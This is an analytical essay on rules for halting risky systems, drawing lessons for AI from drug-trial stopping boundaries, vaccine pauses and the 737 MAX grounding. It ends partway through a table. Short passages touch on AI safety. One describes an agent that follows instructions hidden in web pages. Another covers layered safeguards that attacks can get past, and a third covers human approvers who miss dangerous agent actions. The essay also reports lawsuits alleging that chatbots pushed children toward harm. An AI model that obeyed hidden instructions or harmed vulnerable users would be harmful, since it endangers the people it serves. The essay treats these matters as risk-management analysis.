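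Halting can require stronger evidence than reporting. Under the EU's reporting template for general-purpose models, a reasonable suspicion that a model caused a death is enough to require a report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company could use such a report to start an urgent review, and halt the system at once if the suspected fault could kill someone else before the review ends.

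### Halting for one group or function

Sometimes the harm falls on one group of users. Suppose the triage tool misses 3% of emergencies among adults but 15% among children, who account for a tenth of all emergencies. Its overall miss rate is 4.2%, lower than the nurses' 5%, so the overall rate hides the danger to children. If the nurses miss 5% in both groups, having them sort only the children would cut the overall rate to 3.2%, while halting the tool for everyone would raise it to 5%. A partial halt is therefore better, as long as the hospital knows the fault is limited to children and can reliably separate them from adults. If it doesn't yet know who is at risk, it should start with a wider halt and narrow it later.

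Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters and celebrities, made such a partial halt in late 2025. On 29 October, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Families had been suing for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

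The company therefore knew of alleged harm to children well before it acted. The allegations were unproven, and the company could not tell from the number of lawsuits how many children the chatbots had hurt. But each lawsuit gave it a reason to examine the child's conversations, and one confirmed case of a chatbot pushing a child towards serious harm would have been enough reason to act.

Character.AI does not appear to have decided in advance what level of harm would make it act. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* attributes the changes to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, while Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cites pressure from lawmakers and the lawsuits. Neither explanation specifies a level of harm, so outsiders cannot tell what would have made the company act sooner.

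The halt covered only open-ended chats for under-18s. Adults could still have them, and the company planned to let under-18s make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company phased the chats out over almost four weeks, starting with a limit of two hours a day. This delay is hard to justify for any child whom the chats were seriously harming, though a gradual end may be kinder to a child who has become attached to a character. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that open-ended chats for under-18s ended on 25 November.

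The restriction protects children only if the company can identify them. Neowin reported that the company planned to combine its own age-checking model with outside tools such as Persona, and Bloomberg Government reported questions about the process the day after the announcement. If such checks missed 10% of a million under-18s, 100,000 could continue the chats the company meant to stop.

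## Stopping rules in medicine

The organisers of a large drug trial usually decide before it begins how much harm would make them stop. They write this rule into the protocol, which ethics committees and regulators have to approve. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a statistics textbook chapter, describes the protocol as both the trial's scientific design and its operations manual. Character.AI apparently did not set such a rule in advance for its chatbots.

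### Who stops a trial

A large drug trial typically assigns patients at random to take either the new drug or a placebo or the usual treatment. The patients and their doctors often don't know who is taking what, so they could not tell if the drug were killing people. A data monitoring committee of outside experts can tell, because it reviews the results as they accumulate. It advises the trial's sponsor, often the drug's maker, to continue, change or stop the trial. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), these committees usually have three to nine members and meet once or twice a year.

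The sponsor sets up the committee, so its independence needs protection. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their committee fee. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. All members should agree to a written charter before anyone analyses the results. The charter sets out the meeting schedule, the data members will see and the recommendations they can make.

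At each scheduled review, called an interim analysis, the committee compares the results with a threshold known as a boundary. Crossing the boundary does not stop the trial automatically. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) advise committees to treat boundaries as guidelines and weigh them with everything else they know. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the committee's advice.

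The committee can also recommend a milder step than stopping, such as lowering the dose or excluding a group at special risk. When a trial stops, the investigators may keep observing the participants. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, that ended after 557 of a planned 1,650 participants had joined, because the drug was damaging livers. Dosing stopped immediately, but the investigators followed the participants for another six months in case the harm persisted.

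### Why the rule must come first

Suppose the organisers stop a trial as soon as the difference between the two groups is significant at the 5% level. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time, so a single look at the data has a 5% false-alarm rate. With five equally spaced looks, the rate rises to 14.2%, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. It would be 22.6% if each look used only new patients, but each one includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

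Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a false-alarm rate of 19% for 10 looks, 37% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. If a company compared a new chatbot with the old one every morning and halted the new one at the first significant difference, it would have roughly a 37% chance of a false alarm within 100 days.

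The hospital's triage rule has a similar weakness. A tool as good as the nurses reaches the trigger of seven misses in only about 3 months out of 100, but over 12 monthly reviews it has about a 30% chance of at least one needless halt. Raising the trigger to nine misses would cut that chance to about 3%. However, a tool twice as bad as the nurses would then stay below the trigger in 86 months out of 100, up from 61.

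The hospital could do better by also testing the running total of missed emergencies, as trial statisticians do. Over six months, a tool as good as the nurses would miss about 18 of 360 emergencies, and one twice as bad about 36. A tool as good as the nurses would hardly ever miss 36 by chance.

Choosing a rule in advance also prevents people from picking one to suit the results. Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. By the end, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, so the result is significant if the organisers planned one look at the data. If they planned five, the threshold at each look is a stricter 1.58%, and the result is not significant. An organiser who picked the number of looks afterwards could therefore decide whether the result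 was significant.

Medicine was slow to adopt stopping rules. In a survey that Pocock reports, 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results partway through, but 22 of the 38 trials with responses about stopping rules had none. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* now includes interim analyses and stopping guidelines among the items a trial report should explain.

### Three boundaries for five looks

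Statisticians measure the gap between two groups with a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to luck. If two groups of equal size have a and b harmful events, the z-score is roughly

(a − b) / √(a + b)

A trial that analyzes its data only once, at the two-sided 5% level, uses a z-score threshold of ±1.96. The table gives the thresholds for five equally spaced analyses under the three best-known stopping boundaries.

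| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.413 | 2.040 | 1.96 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14.2% | 5% | 5% | Slightly over 5% |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so it starts very high and falls. The Haybittle–Peto boundary is 3 until the last look, when it is the ordinary 1.96. Some trials use a slightly stricter version, with a significance level of 0.1% at the early looks.

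Suppose 12 patients have died by the first look. If 10 of them were taking the drug and 2 the placebo, the z-score is 2.31, which is significant without an adjustment but crosses none of the three boundaries. A split of 11 to 1 gives 2.89, which crosses only the Pocock boundary. If all 12 were taking the drug, the z-score is 3.46, which also crosses the Haybittle–Peto boundary but is well below the O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

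Each boundary has a drawback. In an example from the University of Washington lecture, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under a boundary like O'Brien–Fleming and 195 under one like Pocock's. Pocock himself recommends against his method. Haybittle–Peto can give an illogical answer. A z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop, but a weaker score of 2.0 at the fifth would be.

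All three methods are awkward if the committee needs an extra meeting. The alpha-spending function is more flexible. It sets how much of the total false-alarm allowance the committee may use by each stage of the trial. The committee can then calculate a boundary whenever it meets, provided that the results so far didn't influence when it meets.

### Why stopping for harm takes less proof

A high early threshold makes sense for testing whether a drug works, since a false claim of benefit could lead doctors to prescribe a useless drug for years. It makes much less sense for testing whether a drug causes harm. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the committee in the example would continue the trial after 12 deaths in the drug group and none in the placebo group.

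The FDA guidance therefore accepts weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. As in the cost-of-error formula, the reason is that a late stop injures volunteers, while a needless one mainly loses time and a possible treatment. If the drug also seems to be saving lives, however, the committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm before it can tell which effect is larger. For this reason, the guidance recommends that a committee monitoring safety also see the evidence of benefit.

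### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The idea was plausible because people with these irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats, and regulators had approved them on that evidence alone. Some doctors thought it unethical to withhold them. For each patient, CAST's investigators first found a drug that suppressed the irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo.

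In September 1988 the committee approved a monitoring plan and looked at the data without knowing which group was which. In one group, 19 of 571 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. The committee decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the placebo.

The plan had no boundary in force yet, but the University of Washington lecture calculates what it would have been. The false-alarm allowance for harm grew in proportion to the number of events, reaching 1.25% just before the end of the trial. The 22 events so far were about 5% of the 425 the investigators expected, so the committee could have used 0.0625%, which puts the boundary for harm at a z-score of −3.22. The actual z-score was −3.43, beyond that boundary.

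By April 1989 there were 48 events, 35 of them in the same group. The committee now asked which group that was and learned it was the drug group. The z-score was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97. After ruling out mislabelled pills and a failure of the random assignment, the committee ended the use of encainide and flecainide. In the seven months between the two meetings, the count had risen by 16 in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group, so the delay may have led to about six extra sudden deaths or cardiac arrests.

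The *Preliminary report* (1989) reported 56 deaths among 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 taking the placebo. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 taking the placebo (3.5%) had died.

The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II. The investigators looked for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992), and this time allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for harm but only 2.5% for benefit. In July 1991, data from the first two weeks of treatment showed 15 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 3 on the placebo, and CAST-II ended too.

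The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but this was the wrong thing to measure. An AI company takes a similar risk when it treats a good score on a safety benchmark as proof that a model does little harm in use. CAST is also a warning against hiding from the committee which patients were taking the drugs. The members thought this would keep them objective, but it let them assume that the drugs were safe.

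People can also apply a justified halt too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's finding to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

### TGN1412 and the first volunteers

A stopping boundary cannot protect participants if all of them are exposed before the first review of the data. On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the dose was 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals. All six who received the drug developed a violent immune reaction and organ failure. None died, but *Living in LALA land* reports that some suffered permanent injury. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reports that the UK regulator suspended the trial, but by then all six men had received the drug.

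The researchers dosed all six volunteers at the same time (*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*). An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended that in trials of this type, researchers should give the first dose to one person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear before dosing anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it in 2017 after a volunteer died in a different drug trial, in Rennes, France. The revised guideline covers criteria for stopping, continuous review of safety data and rules for moving to the next dose (EMA, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*).

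Staggered dosing helps most when the harm is common and appears quickly. If a drug injures everyone who takes it, treating six people one at a time and stopping after the first injury harms one person instead of six. If it injures one person in ten, the same rule reduces the expected number of injuries only from 0.6 to about 0.47, because the first volunteer is usually unharmed and dosing continues. The wait between doses also has to be longer than the reaction takes to appear.

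### Clinical holds

The FDA can stop a trial by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one in progress. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA does not have to show that the drug has hurt anyone. Under a full hold, the sponsor cannot give the drug to new participants and must take existing ones off it unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. A partial hold might forbid only the higher doses.

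To have the hold lifted, the sponsor has to address every problem the FDA identified. The FDA then has 30 days to respond, but the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees, even if that deadline passes without a response. A new trial, by contrast, can normally begin if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days. NIST's stop-use principle does not require outside approval to resume, so an organisation that stops under it can judge for itself that the risk has become manageable.

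### What the vaccine pauses cost

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed blood clots in the brain together with low platelet counts, and one had died. People had received about 6.8 million doses, so this was less than one case per million. But the combination is normally extremely rare, European doctors had just reported it after AstraZeneca's similar vaccine, and the usual treatment for clots, heparin, could make the condition worse. Americans could also get two other vaccines, so a pause would do less harm.

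The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and the rate among women under 50 was about 7 per million. Doctors had also learned how to recognise and treat the condition. The pause therefore produced useful information, even though the agencies concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most countries soon resumed using the vaccine, several with age limits, but Denmark dropped it altogether in April.

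Trust in the vaccine fell sharply. In YouGov polls, the share of people who considered it unsafe rose from 43% in February to 61% in March in France, and from 40% to 55% in Germany. In Britain, which did not suspend it, 77% still thought it safe. This comparison suggests that the suspensions reduced trust, but the polls can't separate their effect from that of the news about clots, and Britons may have trusted the vaccine more because it was developed in Oxford.

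American evidence suggests that the pause damaged trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine rather than in vaccination as a whole. In an April 2021 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and for Moderna's. Yet the share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose slightly, from 61% in March to 64%. Daily vaccinations fell after mid-April, but many of the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their first dose, so the pause may explain little of the decline.

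An AI company that halts a popular system should expect to lose some users permanently, and should count this as a downside of halting. If the company concealed the problem and it later came out, the company would probably lose more trust.

### Which parts suit AI

An independent committee would suit AI companies well, because it separates the people who judge the evidence from those who profit if the system keeps running. It might be hard to staff, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for their developers or for direct competitors, and would fail the FDA's test of independence. A committee that meets twice a year would also be far too slow for an AI agent that can do serious damage in an afternoon. The committee could watch for gradual trends, while someone on duty has the authority to halt the system at once. Sponsors of drug trials know that the FDA can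 impose a hold, and an AI company with no such regulator might find it easier to ignore its committee's advice.

Preset stopping boundaries can also be used for AI systems, as they are in medical trials, but results that trigger an early stop tend to be exaggerated because chance helped them cross the boundary. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the trials with significant results found 0.53 on average. A company that halts a chatbot after a spike in harmful events will therefore probably see fewer when it restarts, even if it has fixed nothing, so a lower count is weak evidence that a repair worked.

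A developer that controls access to its model can easily release it in stages. If a fault harms one user in 100, a release to 1,000 people will almost certainly reveal it, provided the developer detects the harm. If the fault harms one in 100,000, the same release has only a 1% chance of revealing it. Staging offers no protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

Control groups are harder to arrange for AI systems than for medical treatments. A company can randomly assign some users to the old version and compare what happens to them with what happens to users of the new one, but this won't reveal harm to other people. If a criminal uses the new version to attack a bank, the victims may be customers who have never used either version.

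Trials also depend on outcomes that people can count, such as deaths. CAST's committee had 22 events at its first review and 48 at its second. For a catastrophe such as a pandemic started with a model's help, the count would stay at zero until it was too late, so a threshold for halting the model has to be based on something other than that count.

The biggest difference may be that a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while developers often change their models and the instructions and tools around them. The chatbot company in the earlier example needed 1.5 million sessions without a severe event to rule out a rise above its old rate. At 300,000 sessions a week, that takes five weeks. If the company updated its system every week, it would not collect enough evidence about any single version. It could pool data across versions only if the updates were too small to affect safety, which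 is often what it is trying to find out.

Medical AI comes closest to the conditions of a drug trial. Investigators in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard reading by two radiologists. They planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women and decided in advance that screening in the AI group had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, against 5.1 with standard reading, so the trial continued. The final results, published in early 2026, showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerging between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which suggests that AI-supported reading did not miss more dangerous tumours than standard reading did.

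The FDA has moved towards similar monitoring for AI already in use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encourages makers of AI-enabled medical devices to plan how they will track performance after release and respond if it declines. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in practice and what should trigger a closer review. Both are steps towards a stopping rule, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

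Guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025 deals more directly with products that change. A maker can submit a plan that specifies future updates and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. An update that fails its tests should not reach patients. A fault that the tests don't cover could still reach every hospital at once unless the maker releases the update in stages.

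## Grounding aircraft

A design fault in an airliner can also reach hundreds of aircraft before anyone notices it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety. Its main tool against such faults is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule for all aircraft, engines or other equipment of a given type.

### Directives, operating limits and groundings

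Under 14 CFR 39.5, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition probably exists, or will develop, in other products of the same design (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*, 2002). If a truck dents one aircraft's wing, the airline repairs it, but if wings of that design tend to crack after a few years, the FAA issues a directive. The FAA does not have to wait for an accident or show that every aircraft has the fault.

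A directive can require an inspection, which identifies the faulty aircraft and lets the others keep flying. It can also set an operating limit, such as a lower maximum altitude, or require a repair. The deadline matters as much as the task, because the fleet can keep flying if airlines have two years to inspect a part, but if they must inspect it before the next flight, every aircraft is grounded until it has been inspected. In urgent cases, the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to owners and operators, who must comply without waiting for the usual public comment.

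The FAA can also ground aircraft without a directive. A separate law allows an order that takes effect immediately if the agency's head decides there is an emergency related to safety in air commerce. The FAA used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again, and airlines could apply to fly empty aircraft to a repair base. These allowances are a good example of what NIST calls ceasing "in a safe manner".

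### How much risk is too much

Before an airliner enters service, its maker must show that it can land safely after any single failure, and after any combination of failures not shown to be "extremely improbable". Engineers usually take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

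Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If two sensors fail independently, each once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once per 10 billion hours.

For aircraft already in service, the FAA estimates how many people a known fault will kill across the fleet. The formula in FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* amounts to

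expected deaths = faults per flight hour × flight hours × chance that a fault causes a crash × share of occupants killed × number of occupants

In the handbook's example, an entertainment unit has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. The FAA would expect about nine more short circuits over the fleet's remaining 8.5 million hours. About 1 in 200 would lead to a crash, and a crash would kill 68% of those on board. The result is 0.03 "weighted events", which are crashes multiplied by the share of occupants killed. This exceeds the guideline of 0.02 for aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants, so the fault would normally require a repair. The fleet could keep flying in the meantime because the risk on any one flight is tiny.

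The table gives the handbook's main action levels for larger aircraft.

| What the FAA estimates | Level | Action above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life without a required fix | 3 | Treat the fault as a safety issue |
| One person's risk of death per flight hour without a required fix | 1 in 10 million | Treat the fault as a safety issue |
| Deaths before the fix is complete | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline crash | Fix the fault sooner or reduce the risk |
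| One person's risk of death per flight hour before the fix is complete | 1 in 1 million | Consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| The same risk | 1 in 100,000 | Carry no passengers for any period |

These levels come from draft guidance that the FAA released for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). In 2018 the FAA was using a 2011 version of the guidance. The draft describes the levels as "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action", so officials can let the risk exceed even the last level without breaking a rule.

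### The Lion Air crash and the FAA's estimate

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had overstated the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, software called MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, without using a second, independent one to guard against errors.

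The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it. They are harsh on both Boeing and the FAA but draw on internal records and interviews. They found that most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight manual and the FAA had agreed.

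On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added a procedure to the manual for pilots to follow if the aircraft pushed its nose down without their command. The directive did not change the aircraft. FAA officials had deleted the draft's only mention of MCAS. They later said that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. The FAA already intended to require a design change, but until that was ready, safety depended on pilots responding correctly.

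On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its life if Boeing never fixed MCAS. This was nearly 1,000 times the draft handbook's threshold for a safety issue. A review board considered the estimate on 11 December, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the agency expected by July 2019.

### Was it reasonable to keep flying?

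The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. That is one crash for every 9,600 years of aircraft service. At that rate, if about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash was only about 2%, and the expected number of deaths was about four.

At $10 million per life, preventing four deaths would be worth $40 million, or about $16,000 a month for each grounded aircraft. An idle airliner costs far more, so the FAA's decision was defensible under the cost-of-error formula if its estimate was right. However, four expected deaths would exceed the draft handbook's level of one for preventing a second crash.

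The estimate was probably much too low, and the FAA could have found this out by applying it to the past, as the draft handbook recommends. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, while the fleet grew to about 240 aircraft. If the fleet grew steadily, it had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, about 0.02 crashes would be expected in that time, but there had been one.

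One crash is too few to establish a new crash rate, but it should have made the FAA doubt its own estimate. If the true rate was one crash per 170 aircraft-years, the FAA should have expected 1.2 crashes and about 230 deaths by July. Preventing them would have been worth nearly $1 million a month for each grounded aircraft, which was probably enough to justify a grounding.

The estimate's weakest assumption was that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, the same calculation would give more than 150 crashes. FAA guidance allows four seconds to respond, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

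The FAA also lacked a good way to deal with such doubts. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the related FAA order explained how to account for uncertainty in an estimate. It also reported that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method.

Without grounding the fleet, the FAA could still have tried to stop new aircraft from joining it until Boeing had fixed MCAS. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months between the first crash and the second, which exposed more people to a fault that the FAA already knew about.

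### The second crash and the groundings

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

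The FAA had some reason to hesitate. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the agency received preliminary flight data on 11 March but found it too crude to compare with the detailed Lion Air data. Early information about the aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS might not be responsible. However, a second crash so soon was strong evidence against the December estimate, which implied only about a 1% chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March.

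On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flight paths looked alike. It also described a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, which MCAS requires to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. Miller and Gillies (2019) report that this was hours after Canada joined some 40 other countries in barring the aircraft. Boeing had also recommended a suspension, according to Business Jet Traveler. *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) adds that President Trump had called for a grounding order, so the new evidence may not have been the only reason.

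The FAA issued the order after finding only that "some similarities" between the crashes warranted further investigation of a possible shared cause. It was right to act on that finding rather than wait for proof. If each aircraft flew about 3,000 hours a year, the MAX had crashed about once per 400,000 flight hours. That rate is above the draft handbook's level for urgent action but well below its level for stopping passenger flights, 1 in 100,000. An agency that waited for the crash rate to reach that level would have kept the MAX flying after two crashes.

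The FAA's decision in December to let the aircraft keep flying did more harm than the three-day delay that attracted most of the criticism. The December decision left passengers exposed for three months, and 157 people died. During the delay, US airlines had 74 of the aircraft, and at the rate of the first two crashes, the chance that one of them would crash in three days was about 0.4%.

### Returning the MAX to service

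The grounding lasted 20 months. On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its order and published FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which set these conditions for aircraft already built:

- New software activates MCAS only when both sensors detect a dangerous angle, and switches it off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.
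- Airlines must separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a readiness flight with each aircraft before returning it to service.

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a full flight simulator. The FAA tested the procedures jointly with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, using airline pilots of varying experience. It considered about 230 public submissions, and a panel that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed the redesign. FAA (2021) explained that the agency would inspect each newly built MAX itself, and that other countries would decide for themselves when to let the aircraft fly.

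These conditions dealt with the faults in MCAS and pilots' ignorance of it, but the evidence about how pilots would react was still open to question. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Pilot reactions had been the weakest part of the December 2018 estimate, so Boeing should have had no influence over how the FAA measured them.

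### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX as it climbed away from Portland. Flying reported that nobody was seriously hurt and that workers had installed the plug improperly. The FAA grounded the type within hours. A few weeks later it approved an inspection and maintenance process that each of the 171 grounded aircraft had to complete before returning to service. It also refused to let Boeing increase MAX production.

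This time the FAA acted after one event and no deaths, whereas in 2019 it had waited for two crashes and 346 deaths. Its experience with MCAS may have made it quicker to act, but the decision was also easier because a missing panel is visible, and mechanics can check each aircraft for the same fault and release the sound ones. With MCAS, every aircraft had the same software, so inspections could not have separated safe aircraft from dangerous ones.

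### Why the FAA acted late

A review by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's response to the crashes was in line with its own process, HSToday reports. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the FAA waited in March 2019 to obtain and interpret better data, and its leaders did not override internal recommendations to ground the fleet. This suggests that the process was inadequate. The FAA could predict 15 crashes and conclude that the design had to change, yet no rule required it to stop passenger flights in the meantime.

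The process also did not ensure that the estimate reached senior officials. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the House committee's staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

The FAA also depended heavily on Boeing. Both treated pilots as the backup for MCAS. In its draft review of the software in February 2019, the FAA found no breach of its rules. Even the comparison that led to the grounding came from Boeing. A regulator will always need information from the maker, but it can test the most important assumptions itself. A few days of simulator trials with ordinary airline pilots might have shown that the assumption of one failure in 100 was too optimistic.

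The regulators that acted first knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, but they required less proof to ground it. Two crashes of a new model within five months were enough for them to stop flights until someone could explain the cause, while the FAA wanted evidence of a fault first. The other regulators' approach was better because passengers could usually take other aircraft.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

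The legal test for a directive would suit AI well. A developer usually runs identical copies of each model version, so a fault in one copy almost certainly exists in the others. A developer that controls access to the model can withdraw the faulty version from every user at once. However, the danger may depend on the tools and instructions that each deployer adds. A model that sometimes follows instructions hidden in web pages may do little harm as a writing aid but a great deal as an agent with access to bank accounts. The right response might be to limit the agent's operation and repair both.

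Certifying a model against a failure rate would be much harder. Regulators do not require developers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, and it is unclear how a developer could show this. By the rule of three, direct testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the correct combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000. If they are independent, only one attack in a million gets past both, but if half the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, one in 2,000 does. Two copies of the same model are particularly likely to make the same mistakes.

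AI developers can also repeat the FAA's mistake about pilots. A company may decide an unreliable agent is safe because an employee approves each important action. If it assumes employees catch 99% of dangerous actions, it should test that assumption on employees who are busy and don't know a fault is coming. Otherwise its risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, as the FAA's probably was.

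AI failures are also harder to investigate than air crashes. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes, while Boeing assisted. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, also took part and later made recommendations to the FAA. AI has no general equivalent of flight recorders or crash investigators. A developer usually holds the records of what its model did, and the investigation of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was voluntary.

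An AI regulator would therefore depend on the developer even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. It could compensate by acting on weaker evidence, as the first countries to ground the MAX did, and by requiring the developer to hand over its records before the system returns to use.

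## Setting thresholds for catastrophic risk before harm occurs

NIST's third case for stopping, when "catastrophic risks are present", needs a threshold that works before a catastrophe occurs. Ten years without one would be weak evidence of safety, since a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would cause none in ten years about 90% of the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from accidents as aviation did. Near misses such as the Hugging Face breach can improve an estimate of the risk, but the threshold has to rest on a forecast of harm or on what the model can do.

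### What counts as catastrophic

Lawmakers and companies set very different thresholds for the worst harms. Most large developers set theirs in a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. The table compares California's SB 53 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and with three other companies' frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues describe them.

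| Source | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
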